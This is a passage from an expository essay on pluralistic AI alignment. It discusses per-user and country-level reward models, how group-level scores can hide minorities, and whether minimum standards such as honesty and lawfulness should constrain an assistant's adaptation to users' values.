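*R*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) = *λ*ᵢ · *φ*(*x*, *a*),

where *φ* lists the answer's features and *λ*ᵢ lists how much each feature matters to that person. Sharing the features lets the system use what it learns from one person to help another.

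Kang proves that this works well only if the users are diverse enough. Together, their weights must cover every combination of features that could change someone's best answer. If every user weighted cheer and honour equally, for example, the system could learn only the sum of the two from their choices, not each one separately. When the users are diverse enough, a simple learner's total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss keeps growing, though more and more slowly, for every learner in a broad class.

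The proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by a clear margin, so it does not cover cases where the two are close. The practical evidence is mixed. Kang cites studies in which personal scores did better than shared ones, but also one by Rezk and colleagues in which shared scores often did as well or better. One likely reason is that most people provide too few choices for a system to estimate their weights accurately.

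### Scores for countries

Fitting one score to a whole country provides more data. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started with a general reward model and people's choices between chatbot answers in each country. Their full method keeps mainly the choices that the general model would not have predicted confidently. It then gives less weight to a choice the more strongly the general model disagrees with it. In the basic version, a choice counts for

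e^(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

up to a maximum of 1, using the general model's scores. If the general model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the choice counts for 37 percent of its full weight. If the difference is 3 points, it counts for only 5 percent.

The researchers report gains of up to 7 points over ordinary training on a country's choices, with the largest gain in Mexico. Averaged over the seven countries, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 63.4 percent with the smaller of two starting models. With the larger one, the best version of the method raised it only from 62.9 to 63.0 percent. In a separate test against national opinion surveys, the average match rose from about 83 to 90 percent, but the researchers included only four countries, chosen partly because the method had already done well there.

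Oh and colleagues also tested the smaller model on just the choices that the general model got wrong, where a country's people differ from it. The smaller model predicted 27.4 percent of these correctly after ordinary training and 28.7 percent with the tuned version of the new method. Weighting alone reduced the figure to 18.2 percent. The researchers do not want this figure to be too high, because some unusual choices may be errors or express extreme views. But a model that predicts the general view in about seven out of ten disagreements represents a minority poorly. The weighting treats strong disagreement as a reason to doubt a choice, so it works against people whose values really are very different.

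### When groups are not uniform

A score for Mexico merges the preferences of Mexicans just as a global score merges everyone's. If 60 percent of a country's people rank three options as the neighbour's relatives do and 40 percent as the widow's do, the country's score will have the same faults as the score for the guests. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national scores can hide minorities within a country. They also used only English-language data, so the people they studied in Chile and Mexico may not be typical.

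Smaller groups reduce the problem but can't remove it. Halpern and colleagues point to evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so they look for patterns in people's choices instead of sorting people by nationality or age. Their method avoids labelling anyone, but it still represents a whole population with a handful of viewpoints. They kept the number small partly because a separate model for each person could create echo chambers.

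### When one act must serve everyone

The neighbour can hold only one event, no matter how well he knows each guest's preferences, and he can't choose it from their personal scores alone. Critics of pluralism can fairly say that he will eventually have to combine the guests' wishes, whatever he calls the method.

Keeping the scores separate still helps him, because a merged score would have shown him only that the supper was best. With separate scores, he can see that the feast would please most guests but that 40 percent would like it least. He might then look for an option that wasn't on the list, such as an hour of silence followed by a feast, or alternate between the families from year to year.

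A personal assistant can face the same problem, because its answers affect people other than its user. If it helps the neighbour write a funny speech, for example, the widow has to listen to it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes the people who direct a system from those it affects. One of his examples is software that predicts crime from past arrests, where the communities most affected have the least power to correct it. He argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned "enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that institutions have to keep negotiating the answer.

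This is a better question than whether a system matches human values in general, but it leaves institutions to decide how much weight each set of values gets. A committee with six members from the neighbour's family and four from the widow's would choose the feast by majority vote, and a committee with equal numbers might never agree. But the people affected by a committee's decision can find out who made it and ask for a different one.

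### A floor beneath the values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that pluralism gives too much authority to what people happen to value. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A system that matched the population would recommend physical punishment in the same proportion. They want developers to start with competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as minimum requirements that no user or culture can change.

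They welcome pluralism as long as minimum standards are met. An assistant should adapt its language, formality and assumptions about matters such as diet. It should also adapt its advice on questions where neither side is simply right, such as how much people owe their families. But it should not treat bribery as acceptable because it is common locally.

This objection is strong against copying a population's opinions but weaker against the other kinds of pluralism, because Sorensen and colleagues also exclude unreasonable and hateful answers. The disagreement is therefore about what the limits should be and whether they should come first.

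The four requirements don't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. By their own account, physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant would tell parents that such punishment harms children, but none of the four requirements determines how much that harm should count against the parents' wishes. A custom of comforting widows less than widowers could also be legal, and people could follow it without lying to anyone. Kazeev and Phan allow extra safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but those limits need a further value, such as equal concern for everyone affected.

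Another objection is that the floor expresses one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each requirement has a test other than popularity. Facts can show whether a claim is accurate, and results can show whether advice worked. They admit that relying on such tests is itself a choice rooted in a tradition.

Their reply works for many factual claims, but a test for falsehood can't establish how much honesty matters. Suppose the widow's relatives want to hide her husband's death from his frail grandmother, and ask an assistant to write a cheerful letter in his name. The relatives know the letter would be false, but they think kindness matters more. An assistant that refuses is applying a particular view of honesty, which may be the right one, but the facts alone don't prove it.

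### Whether the floor is a single measure

Kazeev and Phan treat competence as the goal and the other three requirements as constraints on how an assistant may pursue it, rather than adding all four together. Even a very useful lie is forbidden, and the assistant can refuse if no useful answer is allowed.

As with honour and cheer marked in whole points, a single number can represent this rule when outcomes are certain but not when they are uncertain. Suppose competence is scored from 0 to 10, a refusal scores 0, and anything that breaks a constraint scores −1. Every permitted answer then scores higher than every forbidden one.

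Suppose one answer has a 99 percent chance of scoring 10 and a 1 percent chance of containing a falsehood, while a safer answer is certain to score 9. If the penalty for a falsehood is 1, the first answer averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89, so the assistant takes the risk. A penalty of 1,000 would make it choose the safer answer, but not if the chance of a falsehood were 1 in 10,000. An infinite penalty would rule out every answer with any chance of error, and the assistant could do little except refuse. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk of a falsehood to accept for a more useful answer, which is the kind of trade-off the constraints were meant to prevent.

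The floor also depends on context in two ways. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's own goal, so the same business plan can be competent advice for someone who wants a quick profit and poor advice for someone who wants a secure income. They also accept that honesty can't be absolute in practice. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They want the assistant's standard of honesty to be somewhat higher than that of the society around it, so how strictly the floor applies would vary from one society to another, but it would always be stricter than the local norm.

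The constraints come closest to being a single fixed measure, because they apply the same pass-or-fail test to everyone. But they don't rank the options that pass. The neighbour can hold the feast, the supper or the vigil without lying, breaking the law or getting any facts wrong, so he and his guests still have to choose among them.
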